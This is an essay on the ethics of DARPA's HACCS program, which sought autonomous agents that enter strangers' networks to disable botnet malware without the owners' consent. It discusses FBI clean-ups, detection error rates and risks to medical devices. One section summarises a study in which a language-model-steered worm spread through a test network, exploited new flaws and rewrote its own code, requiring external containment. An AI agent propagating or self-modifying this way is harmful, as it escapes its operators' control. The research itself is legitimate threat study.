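# DARPA's HACCS program and the ethics of acting on devices without their owners' consent

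## What HACCS was built to do on other people's devices

Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US military. DARPA announced it in August 2017 and has since closed it. The program aimed to build software that could enter an infected network, find the malware and disable it by itself, whether or not the network's owners knew that anything was wrong. A typical owner might be a household with a hijacked webcam and no part in any conflict.

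Hardly anyone seems to have written about the ethics of HACCS itself. Most of the relevant arguments come from an older dispute about remote clean-up (removing or disabling malware on someone else's device over the internet) and from the debate over autonomous weapons. Judging how well those arguments apply to HACCS requires knowing fairly precisely what DARPA asked its contractors to build.

### Why DARPA looked beyond military networks

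A botnet is a large set of devices infected with malware and controlled remotely by someone other than their owners. Each device carries an implant, a malicious program that carries out the attacker's commands. The implant lies dormant most of the time, which is why, according to Defense One's *DARPA Wants to Find Botnets Before They Attack*, owners rarely know that their computer, smartphone or toaster has one. The attacker can use thousands of devices to flood a website with traffic at once, or use a single device as a stepping stone for a break-in elsewhere. The Mirai botnet disrupted internet service on the US East Coast in October 2016, less than a year before DARPA announced HACCS.

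The program began with DARPA's *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS)* (2017), a call for research proposals that opens with the argument for acting outside the defender's own networks. Most botnet devices are in what DARPA called gray space, meaning networks that belong to neutral third parties. The Pentagon could secure every machine it owns and still face the same attacks, because the attacking machines belong to other people.

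In a briefing for bidders, *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS)*, the program's manager, Angelos Keromytis (2017), reviewed the usual remedies for infected devices and their shortcomings. Owners do not patch reliably. Helping them one incident at a time is slow and costly, and most infected devices are outside US jurisdiction. Knocking out the attacker's command server has become less effective because attackers have moved to peer-to-peer networks, which have no central server to seize. The remaining option is to go into the infected devices directly. Keromytis called this feasible in principle "but unreliable and unsafe", citing the worms Welchia, Santy and Hajime as cautionary examples, and described it as risky and illegal for private companies. HACCS was meant to make it reliable and safe for government use.

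DARPA wrote that, to act quickly and widely enough, HACCS had to work even if device owners "are unaware of the infection and are not actively participating". Read strictly, this allows asking owners for consent first, as long as the system doesn't depend on their answer.

### From search to removal

DARPA divided the work into four technical areas. Contractors were to develop all four in parallel, but in use the steps follow one another.

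The first step was to find the botnets. DARPA wanted methods for identifying traffic between implants and their controllers, including traffic designed to escape notice, and then for "fingerprinting" each infected network by determining how many devices it had, their types, and their software and versions. Contractors could probe devices, watch traffic or use existing data sets. One difficulty is that a home router usually presents a single internet address for all the devices behind it, so an outside observer can see that a household has an infection but not which device has it. By the end of the program, the system was meant to cover 80 percent of the world's internet addresses with 95 percent accuracy.

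The operator also uses the fingerprint to work out how to get in. An n-day vulnerability is a software flaw that is publicly known but still unpatched on many devices. Contractors were to build tools that turn public descriptions of such flaws into working methods of entry, with 10 methods in the first phase and 1,000 by the last. When a bidder asked about zero-days (flaws that are not yet publicly known), Keromytis answered, "Just n-days." The restriction probably did little to limit the program. Keromytis cited a Verizon finding that 99.9 percent of the vulnerabilities attackers exploited had been public for more than a year, and a device neglected enough for one intruder to get in is likely to be open to another.

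After entry, HACCS would rely on an autonomous agent, which is software that finds its way through a network and acts on devices without a person approving each step. The agent would move from one device to another inside the same network, a process called lateral movement, until it reached every device with an implant. DARPA assumed that the agent would have at most a partial map of the network. Keromytis suggested teaching it to navigate by learning from human operators in cyber exercises and from the behavior of real attackers.

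To neutralize an implant, the agent would either enter the infected device and disable the malware, or block the malware's traffic from elsewhere in the network, leaving the implant in place but unable to receive orders. The agent was then to terminate cleanly. DARPA asked for the same clean exit when an agent found no botnet in its network, so the planners evidently allowed for agents landing in networks with nothing to remove.

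An agent could block an implant from a device that was not itself infected. In its announcement, DARPA called other devices on the same network "unique vantage points" against an implant and expressed interest in entering them through the cloud services they use. One of Keromytis's slides shows a small network with a router, a printer, a smartphone, an infected PC and an uninfected one, and marks a possible entry point at an uninfected device. A government agent could therefore run on a person's uninfected machine because a neighbor's or flatmate's device was infected.

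The owner might notice the agent, which would not necessarily hide, since both the announcement and the bidders' briefing treat stealth as a low priority. But the four technical areas include no work on notifying the owner or anyone else.

The last technical area was integration. One contractor would join the pieces into a single system, supply the means of neutralizing implants, and run the evaluation in a role DARPA called "Voice-of-the-Offense". This contractor could hold no contract in the other three areas, which kept it from evaluating its own work. Only the integrator needed staff with Top Secret clearances. The program was to end with a demonstration in a Defense Department exercise. The technology would then go to agencies that already had the legal authority to use it, which DARPA called transition partners.

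### Who decides what

The ethics depend heavily on which choices people make beforehand and which they leave to the software. DARPA's public documents do not set out this division in one place, but readers can piece it together.

People would choose which botnet to target and write the rules of operation, which would set limits on a HACCS agent, such as which networks were off limits, how far it could move and when it had to stop. DARPA expected some kinds of networks and devices to be off limits, and the fingerprinting contractors had to supply the information an agent would need to recognize them. Power grids and factories were within the program's scope, but the rules would determine whether and how an agent could act there. When asked, Keromytis said the rules could let an agent stay on a device for a limited time to protect it from later infections. By the final phase, contractors were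 to have verified the rules formally, meaning with mathematical proof.

Once inside, the agent would decide the rest: which route to take, which devices to pass through, which ones carry an implant, whether to enter an infected device or block its traffic from somewhere else, and whether the job is done. Nobody could make these choices in advance, because nobody would yet know the network's layout. So a person might have approved every rule without knowing that the agent was passing through a particular family's printer.

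Defense One described the eventual HACCS system as one that would "spot, raid and neutralize" infected devices without human involvement. DARPA's own wording is narrower. It calls for autonomy in moving and acting within a network, but leaves open whether a person would approve each entry into a new one. The published design would allow an operator either to approve every network individually or to start a campaign against a million of them, which would put the operator in quite different moral positions.

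### What became of the program

DARPA planned to start on April 2, 2018 and run three phases of 16 months each, so the research would have ended in the spring of 2022. Bidders for the integration work could add two optional years to help agencies adopt the results.

DARPA awarded the contracts roughly on schedule. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Kudu Dynamics joins DARPA trusted computing project to devise cyber security* (2018) lists three from April 2018: $6.5 million to Aarno Labs, $7.3 million to Sotera Defense Solutions and $7.9 million to Kudu Dynamics. ExecutiveBiz reported two more, $8.7 million to Systems & Technology Research and $7.5 million to Arizona State University, and said there were 30 offers. In late August the security firm Packet Forensics received $1.2 million. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Packet Forensics pursues DARPA trusted computing project to devise cyber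 security* describes the firm as working on everything from fingerprinting to the agents. But a DARPA spokesperson quoted by Defense One, who is the better authority, said the firm's technology was only for the part of the program that finds botnets.

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), a document supporting the agency's request to Congress, disclosed part of the HACCS budget, although Keromytis had told bidders it would stay undisclosed. It lists $15.2 million for fiscal year 2018, $19.0 million for 2019 and a requested $22.5 million for 2020. According to the same entry, contractors would test the agents in synthetic environments with transition partners in 2019, and DARPA would evaluate the agents' behavior in "contained environments" in 2020. The 2017 briefing went further and mentioned testing "in real conditions as opportunities arise", but it is unknown whether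 any such opportunity arose.

There is very little public information about HACCS after that. On July 30, 2020, DARPA's acting director, Peter Highnam, told reporters that HACCS was making strides, as Munoz (2020) reported for the defense publication Janes. This appears to be the agency's last public statement on the program's progress. DARPA now marks its program page "This program is now complete", but the page gives no results and still describes in the future tense what the program will investigate.

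No final evaluation of HACCS or record of its operational use appears to be public. This is weak evidence about whether the system worked or was used, because DARPA had reserved the right to restrict publication of sensitive results, and an agency that sent such agents into foreign networks would have obvious reasons to keep it secret. But there is also no known test in which the assembled system cleaned a real network without breaking something, so for now an ethical assessment of HACCS can only judge its design.

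### What an AI agent can do in 2026

Whatever the HACCS contractors achieved, software can now find its way through an unfamiliar network alone. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm, malware that copies itself from machine to machine, steered by a freely available language model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. A software framework broke each attack into stages and gave the model relevant security information. The team, based mostly at the University of Toronto, released the worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, a mix of Linux, Windows and internet-connected devices, with no map and no human help. Over 15 runs of seven days each, it gained administrator-level control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4. It also used public advisories to exploit three vulnerabilities published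 after the model's training had ended, which is close to what DARPA had wanted from its n-day tools. The conditions favored the worm, since, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge, every machine had at least one planted weakness and none ran active defenses. Even so, most individual break-in attempts failed, and the worm needed about five days to reach half the network. On several occasions it rewrote its own code after a failure, so the team enforced containment from outside the virtual machines, where the agent could not reach. A HACCS agent in a stranger's network would be constrained only by the rules its makers had written into it. The Toronto worm was built to demonstrate a threat, not to serve as a defensive tool. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting it to find and patch weaknesses, but according to the University of Toronto, the lab was still developing countermeasures when it released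 the work. The worm was not assigned to remove malware or leave its hosts undisturbed, so the experiment did not test whether an agent can clean up a network safely.

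## Acting without the owner's consent

Hardly anyone wants malware on their router. Whether removing it without the owner's permission is acceptable depends on what could take the place of that permission, and there are several possibilities.

An owner gives actual consent by agreeing to the plan after someone explains it. Consent is presumed when nobody asks the owner but the owner would agree if asked, which is how doctors justify treating an unconscious patient. A court or government can also authorize entry into a device in the owner's place, making the entry lawful even if the owner would have refused. Other justifications don't require consent. Defense of others permits proportionate force to stop an attack on them, and necessity permits infringing an innocent person's rights when that is the only way to secure a much greater good.

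Presumed consent is the easiest of these to claim, but it is weaker than it looks. Owners who would be glad to have the malware removed may still object to a stranger accessing their device to remove it, and may care a great deal who the stranger is. Presumed consent is also meant for people who cannot be asked. A doctor who could wake a patient to ask for consent would have to do so. DARPA left room for asking owners, but its plan for HACCS included no work on contacting them.

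### Four premises

The case for going in anyway comes in pieces from different writers, nearly all of them discussing private counterattacks or FBI operations rather than HACCS. Put together, it needs four premises:

1. The device is harming other people.
2. Its owner cannot or will not fix it in time.
3. The intervention takes little from the owner.
4. Whoever intervenes has the standing to do so.

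An obvious objection to the claim about harm is that the owner has done nothing wrong. The philosopher Patrick Lin (2016) replies in *Ethics of Hacking Back* that this may not matter. He compares hijacked "zombie" computers to a person whom criminals have forced to take part in an armed robbery or a suicide bombing. Police may use force against that person without first deciding who is to blame, because the threat alone is enough. But Lin doubts the comparison, because the coerced robber is currently pointing a gun, whereas a hijacked computer may no longer be part of an attack. Going after it then looks more like shooting at a robber who is running away.

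That doubt matters for HACCS because implants are dormant most of the time. Just Security's *We're From the Government, We're Here to Help*, which defends one of the FBI's operations, offers a better comparison for a dormant implant: a bomb that criminals have planted on private property and can set off whenever they like. Few people would want the police to find the property's owner before dealing with the bomb. The comparison works for a botnet whose controllers are still active, but much less well for one they have abandoned.

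Lin also considers a public-health argument, which compares pushing a security patch onto an infected computer to treating a contagious patient by force. This argument would permit action against every infected machine, while self-defense covers only those that are attacking. HACCS needs the broader permission because it was designed to clear whole botnets. But Lin notes that such powers normally belong to health authorities, and quarantine officers can at least identify their patients.

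None of this covers an uninfected printer that a HACCS agent enters only to reach another device. The printer is harming nobody, so only necessity, not defense of others, could justify entering it. The closest discussion is *The Ethics of Tracing Hacker Attacks through the Machines of Innocent Persons*, which considers victims who break into a chain of other people's computers to find out who attacked them. It concludes that neither defense nor necessity ordinarily justifies private parties in doing this. A government has a better claim than a private victim, and stopping malware does more direct good than identifying a culprit. But the computers in that chain had at least carried the attack, while the printer has no connection to it beyond sharing a network. The operator would therefore have to show that there was no other way in, not just that the printer was the quickest.

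It also matters who owns the printer. If it belongs to the owner of the infected PC, the person who bears the intrusion also benefits from it, whereas an innocent flatmate who owned the printer would bear the intrusion because of someone else's infection. An agent inside the network usually couldn't determine whose printer it was.

There is good evidence that owners fail to act. Conficker was one of the largest botnets ever seen. Defenders had "sinkholed" it, redirecting its traffic to their own servers, and the attackers had abandoned it. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) used the sinkhole's records to measure how quickly people cleaned their machines. Six years on, nearly a million machines were still infected. People appeared to clean their machines even more slowly than they replaced computers running Windows XP, and the anti-botnet centers that several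 countries had set up to help had no visible effect.

But this evidence doesn't fit the claim about harm well. The owners of machines infected with Conficker, and their internet providers, had little reason to hurry, because the botnet was no longer receiving commands. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some providers judged it too small a threat to act on. Some of the infected machines were also part of another botnet, GameoverZeus, so they weren't harmless. Still, the study shows how long infections last when nobody treats them as urgent. The FBI's operations are better evidence of how owners respond to an urgent warning about an active botnet.

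Damage is only part of what an intervention takes from the owner. Lin points out that someone who peeks at your online diary has wronged you even if they do you no harm. An agent that enters a family's devices and removes one program would similarly wrong the family, even if it left everything working.

### Schneier and the AntibIoTic worm

In *Benevolent Worms*, a 2008 post that repeats an argument from 2000, the security writer Bruce Schneier calls spreading patches by worm a stupid idea. Schneier thinks that patching other people's machines without their consent is wrong and that better engineering cannot fix the problem. Good software distribution lets people choose what they want, stop an installation, uninstall the result and see what is on their machine. A worm spreads better when it gives people less of this control, so improving its spread makes it a worse way to deliver software.

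Part of this objection does not apply to a HACCS agent, because its rules of operation would limit its spread without anyone having to halt it. The part about choice still applies, because the operator would write those rules and the owner would have no say in them.

One reader of Schneier's blog questioned why consent should matter, given that nobody has a right to start a fire and then keep the fire department out. The argument is stronger for removing malware than for patching. Another reader deliberately kept an old iMac on an outdated system to reproduce the behavior of old software, and a surprise update would have spoiled the work. Almost nobody has a comparable reason for keeping malware. If a HACCS agent stayed on a device to guard against later infections, the operator would be deciding how someone else's machine should run.

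In *AntibIoTic*, De Donno, Dragoni and colleagues (2017) defend something close to what Schneier rejects. They had designed but not fully built a worm, modeled on Mirai, that breaks into insecure connected devices, removes any malware and tries to notify the owner. If the owner does nothing, the worm secures the device itself, for instance by changing the administrator's password or updating the firmware. If a reboot wipes the worm from memory, it breaks in again.

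De Donno and colleagues defend their proposed white botnet by arguing that manufacturers' negligence has let the situation get out of control. They add that some owners might welcome the help, since they lack the skill to secure a device and in some countries could be breaking the law by leaving it open. But they acknowledge that breaking in is illegal in several countries, that someone could hijack the botnet, and that the plan asks owners to "blindly trust" strangers. They would make open-source code mandatory and ideally limit administrators to releasing a device or shutting down the whole botnet. They say that nobody should take this path, and that they propose it only because something has to be done.

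HACCS would not meet those conditions, because DARPA could keep its results unpublished. Even under AntibIoTic, owners learn of the worm only after it has entered their device, so they can take over the repair but cannot refuse entry. De Donno and colleagues have a reasonable case for removing malware, but Schneier's argument against changing passwords is much stronger than theirs for it, because an owner who misses the notification could be locked out of the device.

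The remaining question is who has standing to act. Lin suggests that when a state fails to protect people online, some of the right to defend themselves may return to them. Lin takes no position in the 2016 paper on whether victims should use that right, but in Stanford CIS's *When Companies Get Hacked, Should They Be Allowed to Hack Back?* calls it "much too premature" to allow hacking back without a process for authorizing or reviewing counterattacks. A government agency needs authority over the particular owner whose device it enters, rather than a right that returns to victims, and in the United States the FBI has obtained that authority from judges.

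### The FBI and the Exchange servers

In early 2021, attackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers through flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched. They left behind web shells, small programs that let them come back and run commands. Microsoft publicized the attacks on March 2, and owners removed the web shells from thousands of machines, but hundreds of US servers still had them at the end of the month. On April 13, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* (2021) disclosed that the FBI had removed one early hacking group's remaining web shells, with a warrant but without asking the owners.

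The affidavit attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021) describes a narrow operation. The FBI listed each web shell by its file path and included only servers that appeared to be in the United States. Agents would log in through each web shell with its password, copy the shell as evidence, and send a one-line command to delete it. The warrant did not authorize them to copy anything else or change how the servers worked.

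Beforehand, the FBI tested the command on its own server, where it deleted the web shell and affected nothing else. The FBI also reviewed the code and briefed an outside expert. Just Security describes this as validation by an external expert, which is more than the affidavit supports, because an expert who was briefed may not have tested the code.

The FBI got permission to delay telling owners for up to 30 days, on the grounds that early notice could tip off the attackers. It then planned to email owners whose contact details were public and ask internet providers to notify the rest, so some owners may never have found out.

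Iftimie (2021), in *No Server Left Behind*, thinks the operation was justified. Iftimie, a former national security official at the Justice Department, argues that many of the remaining victims were small and medium-sized businesses, outmatched by state-sponsored attackers, and that the FBI probably had no reliable way to contact them all quickly. The operation touched only one file per web shell, and a neutral judge had reviewed the plan. Iftimie concedes that this restraint left the servers open to another break-in, because the FBI did not patch the original flaw. HACCS would face the same trade-off, since an agent that changes less is easier to justify but may have to be sent back sooner.

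Just Security also supports the operation and proposes questions for the government to consider before the next one, such as whether it can identify every target precisely and whether there is time to ask owners first. It also recommends finding out whether the owners were grateful afterward. That would be an easy way to test whether consent can be presumed, which anyone planning to rely on presumed consent for thousands of households should want to know.

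The critics mostly accept that the outcome was good. In *The FBI Is Now Securing Networks Without Their Owners' Permission*, Schneier (2021) called the operation extraordinary and could think of no real-world parallel. Joel Schwarz, a former cybercrime prosecutor writing for Bloomberg Law, argued that the rule the FBI relied on, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, is for gathering evidence, not cleaning computers. Deleting code from someone's machine without authorization would normally be a crime under the same statute the attackers had broken, so the operation's legality depended heavily on the warrant.

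Edgar (2024), in the Lawfare article *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices*, doubts that a search warrant is enough to authorize such operations. The judge hears only from prosecutors and decides whether there is probable cause, a fairly low standard. It isn't the judge's job to ask whether the operation will work or what could go wrong. The warrants had also grown broader. Those for the clean-up of home routers that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, was using to hide its traffic covered any router in the United States with the malware. Edgar wants Congress to authorize such operations by statute where voluntary methods have failed, and to let courts seek independent technical advice.

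A new statute would answer Schwarz's objection, but it would not be enough to answer Edgar's in the case of HACCS. The Exchange operation was easy to review because it consisted of a list of files and a simple command. An agent that chooses its route after entering a network cannot be submitted with such a list, so a judge could examine only its rules of operation. Edgar would also forbid the operation to acquire any other data from the targeted devices, a condition that is hard to meet with an agent that has to learn its way around a network.

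### From Coreflood to Gootloader

In its 2011 takedown of Coreflood, a botnet that stole financial information, the FBI stopped the malware on infected computers without asking their owners, but required written consent to remove it permanently. The contrast people sometimes draw with the Exchange operation, that the FBI asked owners first, therefore applies only to removal. According to the *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011), the FBI seized the botnet's control servers and ran substitutes under a court order. Whenever an infected computer in the United States called in, the substitute sent Coreflood a command to stop running. The effect lasted only until the computer restarted and Coreflood tried to run again. Iftimie notes that the owners received instructions for opting out.

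In the Coreflood case, the government suspended the malware without the owners' consent and deleted it only with consent. That seems a sensible place to draw the line, since a suspension is easy to reverse. The HACCS option of only blocking an implant's traffic seems similar, but the agent would have to break into a device on the network to do it, while the computers infected with Coreflood contacted the FBI's server themselves.

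The FBI had trouble asking the owners of computers infected by the Coreflood botnet for consent. In *Declaration of Briana Neumiller* (2011), the FBI agent explains that the bureau sorted infected addresses into three groups: those of internet providers' customers, whose names it did not readily know; those of identifiable organizations, including about 20 hospitals or health care companies; and those abroad. It gave a consent form only to the identifiable organizations. iTnews' *FBI details difficulties defanging Coreflood botnet* concluded that the FBI could not uninstall the malware for most victims, partly because it had no direct way to ask them.

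The journalist Brian Krebs (2011) reported that by June the FBI had notified hundreds of identifiable victims and had sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to the computers of 24 of them. All 24 had consented in writing, and none reported any ill effects. They were a small share of the victims notified, though some of the others may have cleaned their own machines or preferred to do so. These figures are weak evidence that an owner who hears about an infection will want the government to remove it.

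The most recent case is Gootloader, malware that criminals spread through compromised websites and used to sell access to ransomware gangs. On November 12, 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) announced its removal from more than 100 servers, some of which hosted WordPress sites. Officials again cited court authorization. Meanwhile, the Shadowserver Foundation, a security nonprofit, worked with internet providers and response teams to identify infected systems and help notify victims. The FBI's *Gootloader Malware Using SEO Poisoning and Compromised Websites to Gain Initial Access* (2026) counts more than 1,000 infected WordPress sites as of October, so many probably remained infected after the removal, though one server can host many sites. A public website usually has an operator or hosting company that someone can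 reach, so the argument that there was nobody to ask is weaker here than it is for a home router.

### Owners abroad

The FBI confined its Coreflood commands, the Exchange removals and the Volt Typhoon clean-up to machines in the United States. HACCS could not have done its job within that limit, because most infected devices were outside US jurisdiction. A US judge's approval cannot replace the consent of a device owner in another country. Presumed consent is also weaker abroad, because someone who would welcome a clean-up by the local police might not welcome software sent by a foreign military.

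The owner's government could give permission instead, and police forces already work this way. In the Coreflood case, the FBI sorted the foreign addresses by country so that its attachés could pass them to the local authorities. In June 2026, police from the Netherlands, Canada, the United States and Germany acted together against SocGholish, malware that spreads through hijacked websites. According to the Shadowserver Foundation, 14,971 WordPress sites were cleaned. Cooperation can therefore work on a fairly large scale, but it can be slow, and it won't help when the government being asked runs the botnet itself.

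An operator who acted without that permission would have to rely on necessity or the defense of others, and would also risk a conflict between states. Lin warns that a government may mistake a private counterattack from abroad for a military one, and a HACCS operation would actually be military. Lin nonetheless thinks the fear of escalation is overstated, because two decades of cross-border attacks had caused little of it by 2016. The household in Brazil would still have no reason to accept the intrusion, even if that record reassures governments.

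Leaving infected foreign computers alone may do less harm than one would expect. During the first ten days of the Coreflood operation, daily check-ins from infected computers fell by nearly 90 percent in the United States and by more than 75 percent abroad, where the FBI sent no stop command. (The figures count check-ins, not computers.) The U.S. government presented the gap as evidence that the command worked. The foreign decline also shows how far a botnet can shrink when its operators lose their servers and can no longer update the malware, which gives antivirus companies time to catch up. Seizing servers only works if the botnet has central ones, so the case for entering foreign devices without permission is strongest against peer-to-peer botnets, which have none, in countries whose governments will not help.

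## The risk of harm to medical and other critical systems

The case for entering devices without consent assumes that the intervention imposes little on the owner. That assumption can fail in three ways. The agent may enter a network that has no infection, or it may break something on a device that it was right to enter. It may also remove the malware as planned from a device that somebody's safety depends on, at a moment when even a short interruption is dangerous. Better detection and better code reduce false alarms and crashes, but they do little to protect a patient whose medical device restarts while in use.

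### Clean networks mistaken for infected ones

DARPA wanted contractors to detect botnets and fingerprint networks with 80 percent accuracy in the first phase, 90 percent in the second and 95 percent in the third. The announcement does not define accuracy, and the definition matters because most networks are clean.

Suppose an operator scans 100 million networks, 1 percent of them infected, with a test that is right 95 percent of the time on both infected and clean networks. The test would flag 950,000 of the million infected networks, but also 4,950,000 of the 99 million clean ones. About 84 percent of the flagged networks would be clean. At the first phase's 80 percent accuracy, the share would be about 96 percent.

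Other definitions of accuracy give very different results. If accuracy means the share of flagged networks that are infected, only one flagged network in 20 would be a mistake. If it means the share of all networks classified correctly, the target is nearly useless here, because a detector that labeled every network clean would score 99 percent.

The illustration may well be too pessimistic about a real operation. Repeated exchanges between a device and a known botnet controller are much stronger evidence of infection than a positive result from a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, and an operator could require several independent signs before sending an agent. But with 1 percent of networks infected, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 1 percent for infected networks to make up even half of those flagged.

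DARPA wanted agents that found no botnet to exit cleanly. A clean exit limits how long an agent stays in the wrong network, but the agent has to break in before it can find out whether a botnet is there. The owner of that network was harming nobody, so the operator's only defense would be that it made an honest mistake, and that defense is weak if the operator knew in advance that mistakes would be common.

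Errors in fingerprinting can also lead an agent to use the wrong method of entry. If the 95 percent applied to each device separately and errors were independent, fingerprinting would correctly identify all ten devices in a household only 60 percent of the time. DARPA asked for methods of entry that are safe even on misidentified devices. This is demanding because the contractor has to show that an attack meant for one device does no damage to any other device it might plausibly be used on.

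### Breaking a device while fixing it

Many methods of entry work by corrupting a program's memory, and a slight error can crash the program instead. DARPA listed the stability and side effects of these methods among the main research challenges. At the bidders' briefing, someone asked whether an agent could affect the rest of an infected network, for example by cutting off traffic unrelated to the botnet. Keromytis answered that DARPA preferred to minimize side effects, and that contractors would have to understand and quantify any they could not avoid. DARPA did not say how large a side effect it would accept.

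The worm Welchia, one of Keromytis's examples of unsafe clean-up, spread in August 2003 through the same Windows flaw as the Blaster worm. It deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. But it searched for more machines so aggressively that its traffic clogged entire networks, including those of Air Canada and the US Navy and Marine Corps. A HACCS agent with limits on its movement would be unlikely to generate that much traffic. Restarts are a more relevant risk, since some repairs require them and the owner would have no say in the timing.

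This kind of damage can happen even with the owner's consent. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Hospitals postponed procedures and airlines canceled flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not start properly, and people had to repair them by hand.

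The comparison with CrowdStrike overstates the risk of HACCS in one respect. CrowdStrike's software runs at the core of the operating system, where one error can stop the whole machine, while a HACCS agent could often work with fewer privileges. In most other respects HACCS would be worse placed. CrowdStrike had its customers' permission and its own software already running on their machines, and the customers learned within hours what had happened and how to fix it. If an unannounced HACCS agent crashed a router, the router's owner would get no such explanation or instructions.

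### Hospitals and power grids

The program's scope included critical infrastructure, and DARPA left it to the rules of operation whether and how an agent could act there. It is reasonable not to leave software engineers to decide whether an agent may enter a power station. But the rules only help if the agent can recognize what it must avoid. An operator could exclude the internet addresses of known hospitals in advance, but this would miss a ventilator in a patient's home, which is behind an ordinary household router. Excluding hospitals altogether would also give attackers a reason to put their implants there if they worked out that agents stay away.

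In 2008, Cody Pierce and Pedram Amini, researchers at the security firm TippingPoint, faced a small version of this decision. *Kraken Botnet Infiltration Triggers Ethics Debate* (Naraine, 2008) reports that they had worked out how the roughly 400,000 computers in the Kraken botnet found their controller. The malware generated a predictable list of domain names, so they registered some of them. In seven days, their server received more than 1.8 million requests, mostly from home broadband users. They could have replied with a command that shut down the malware's communications, which Pierce said would have taken one more click.

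Pierce and Amini favored cleaning the infected computers. David Endler, TippingPoint's director of security research, objected that nobody knew what else those computers were doing: "What if that target system is responsible for someone's life support?" Pierce compared an infected computer to a wild driver who endangers everyone on the street, and he compared doing nothing to walking away from a mugging. TippingPoint left the computers alone, and Endler cited liability as one of the key reasons.

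Endler's position fits the common moral view that causing harm is worse than allowing it. If TippingPoint's command had stopped a ventilator, TippingPoint would have killed the patient, whereas the criminals would have done so if their malware had stopped it. Pierce's mugging comparison fairly challenges this view, because most people think bystanders should sometimes step in. But someone who breaks up a mugging can see who is involved, while Pierce and Amini could see only a request from an unknown computer.

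The philosopher Kenneth Himma raised the same danger in 2004, arguing that the effects on a network of hijacked computers could impair a life-support system and kill innocent bystanders. Jay Kesan and Ruperto Majuca, in a paper on hacking back, asked whether driving would then be wrong too, since any driver might kill somebody. Dittrich and Carpenter's *The Legal and Ethical Challenges with Aggressive Computer Security Research* (2014) quotes both sides and treats the risk as credible, citing a 2006 guilty plea by a man whose botnet had disrupted a Seattle hospital and a CNET report on Conficker in hospitals.

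Those cases show that botnets reach hospital machines, so Himma's worry is plausible. But the problem in both was malware rather than a clean-up, so they count just as much against leaving infections in place.

The comparison with driving is weaker when it comes to scale. A driver puts a few people at small risk on each trip, whereas a botnet clean-up puts hundreds of thousands of machines at small risk at once. If one Kraken computer in 100,000 had supported somebody's life (an invented number), TippingPoint's command would have reached four such computers. It might well have harmed nobody, since it only stopped the malware's process. A HACCS agent would do considerably more to a device, although its fingerprinting would give the operator some of the knowledge that Endler lacked.

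Other researchers, like TippingPoint, have decided against altering malware on infected machines. The team that took over the Torpig botnet could have sent it a blank configuration file, which might have removed the list of websites it was targeting. The team, quoted by Dittrich and Carpenter, held back in case this changed the malware's behavior on a critical machine such as a hospital server.

Leaving the malware alone can also endanger hospitals, so the hospital example does not settle the question. *A Case Study in Ethical Decision Making Regarding Remote Mitigation of Botnets* (Dittrich, Leder and Werner, 2010) considers what would happen if somebody released a "good worm" against Conficker. It cites reports that Conficker had infected critical medical equipment in US hospitals and more than 800 computers at hospitals in Sheffield, England. In Houston, it forced the municipal courts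 to close for a day, and police temporarily stopped making arrests for some minor offenses.

Dittrich and colleagues give arguments for and against cleaning up infected machines, without choosing a side. In favor, they note that harm grows the longer a machine stays infected, and that virus scanners have also crashed systems but have done mostly good. Against, they say they know of no "good" worm that was completely good, and they warn that an uncoordinated clean-up might crash patient care systems.

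Their table of stakeholders for a different botnet, Storm, separates the owners of infected computers from members of the public who rely on those owners for services such as health care and emergency calls. Both groups are primary stakeholders, but physical harm appears only among the risks to the public. Hospital patients are in that group. They don't own the infected machine, so they can't give the owner's consent, yet they bear the worst of the risk whether or not somebody cleans it.

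This affects how much the difference between causing and allowing harm should matter. When the malware endangers the same patient whom the clean-up might harm, the clean-up resembles a medical treatment, and it makes sense to compare the two risks directly. But if an agent passes through an uninfected heart monitor to reach an infected PC elsewhere in the hospital, the operator is putting one patient at risk for other people's benefit, and Endler's caution seems right.

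An operator can't compare the risks without information from the hospital, whose staff know which machines are attached to patients and when they will be free. Asking them therefore helps protect patients, as well as respecting the staff's right to be asked. Hospitals are also easier to find than most owners. The FBI identified about 20 hospitals and health care companies among the victims of Coreflood. The argument that there is nobody to ask is therefore weakest for hospitals, where a mistake could kill someone. An operator might still have to act if an attack were under way and nobody at the hospital responded.

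### What proof and testing can establish

Besides the rules of operation, contractors were to use mathematical proof, DARPA's most ambitious safeguard, to verify 30 percent of the agent's code in the first phase, 75 percent in the second and 95 percent in the third.

Verification begins with a specification, an exact statement of what a program must and must not do. A HACCS specification might require that the agent never contact an address on a list of excluded networks and always stop within an hour. A proof then shows that the program obeys the specification in every situation that the proof's assumptions cover, including situations nobody has tried. This is much stronger evidence than trial runs, even on the 10,000 simulated network layouts that DARPA planned for the final phase. This sort of technique could also have prevented the CrowdStrike crash, which happened when a program read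 memory beyond the end of its data.

Proof would have done little about Welchia, because the worm's author deliberately wrote the search that flooded those networks. A program can follow its rules perfectly and still cause harm if the rules are bad or its information is false. For instance, contractors could prove that an agent never enters a device labeled as medical equipment, but if the fingerprint labels a ventilator as an ordinary Windows PC, the agent will enter it. The proof also wouldn't cover the ventilator's own software, which the contractor may never have seen and which might react badly to a simple scan. The unverified 5 percent of the agent's code could also cause harm, unless the verified part can block its actions.

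A more cautious rule would make the agent stop whenever it could not confidently identify a device. Contractors could also prove that the agent followed this rule. But DARPA wanted agents for networks that were partly or completely unknown, where the rule might make the agent stop too often to clean much.

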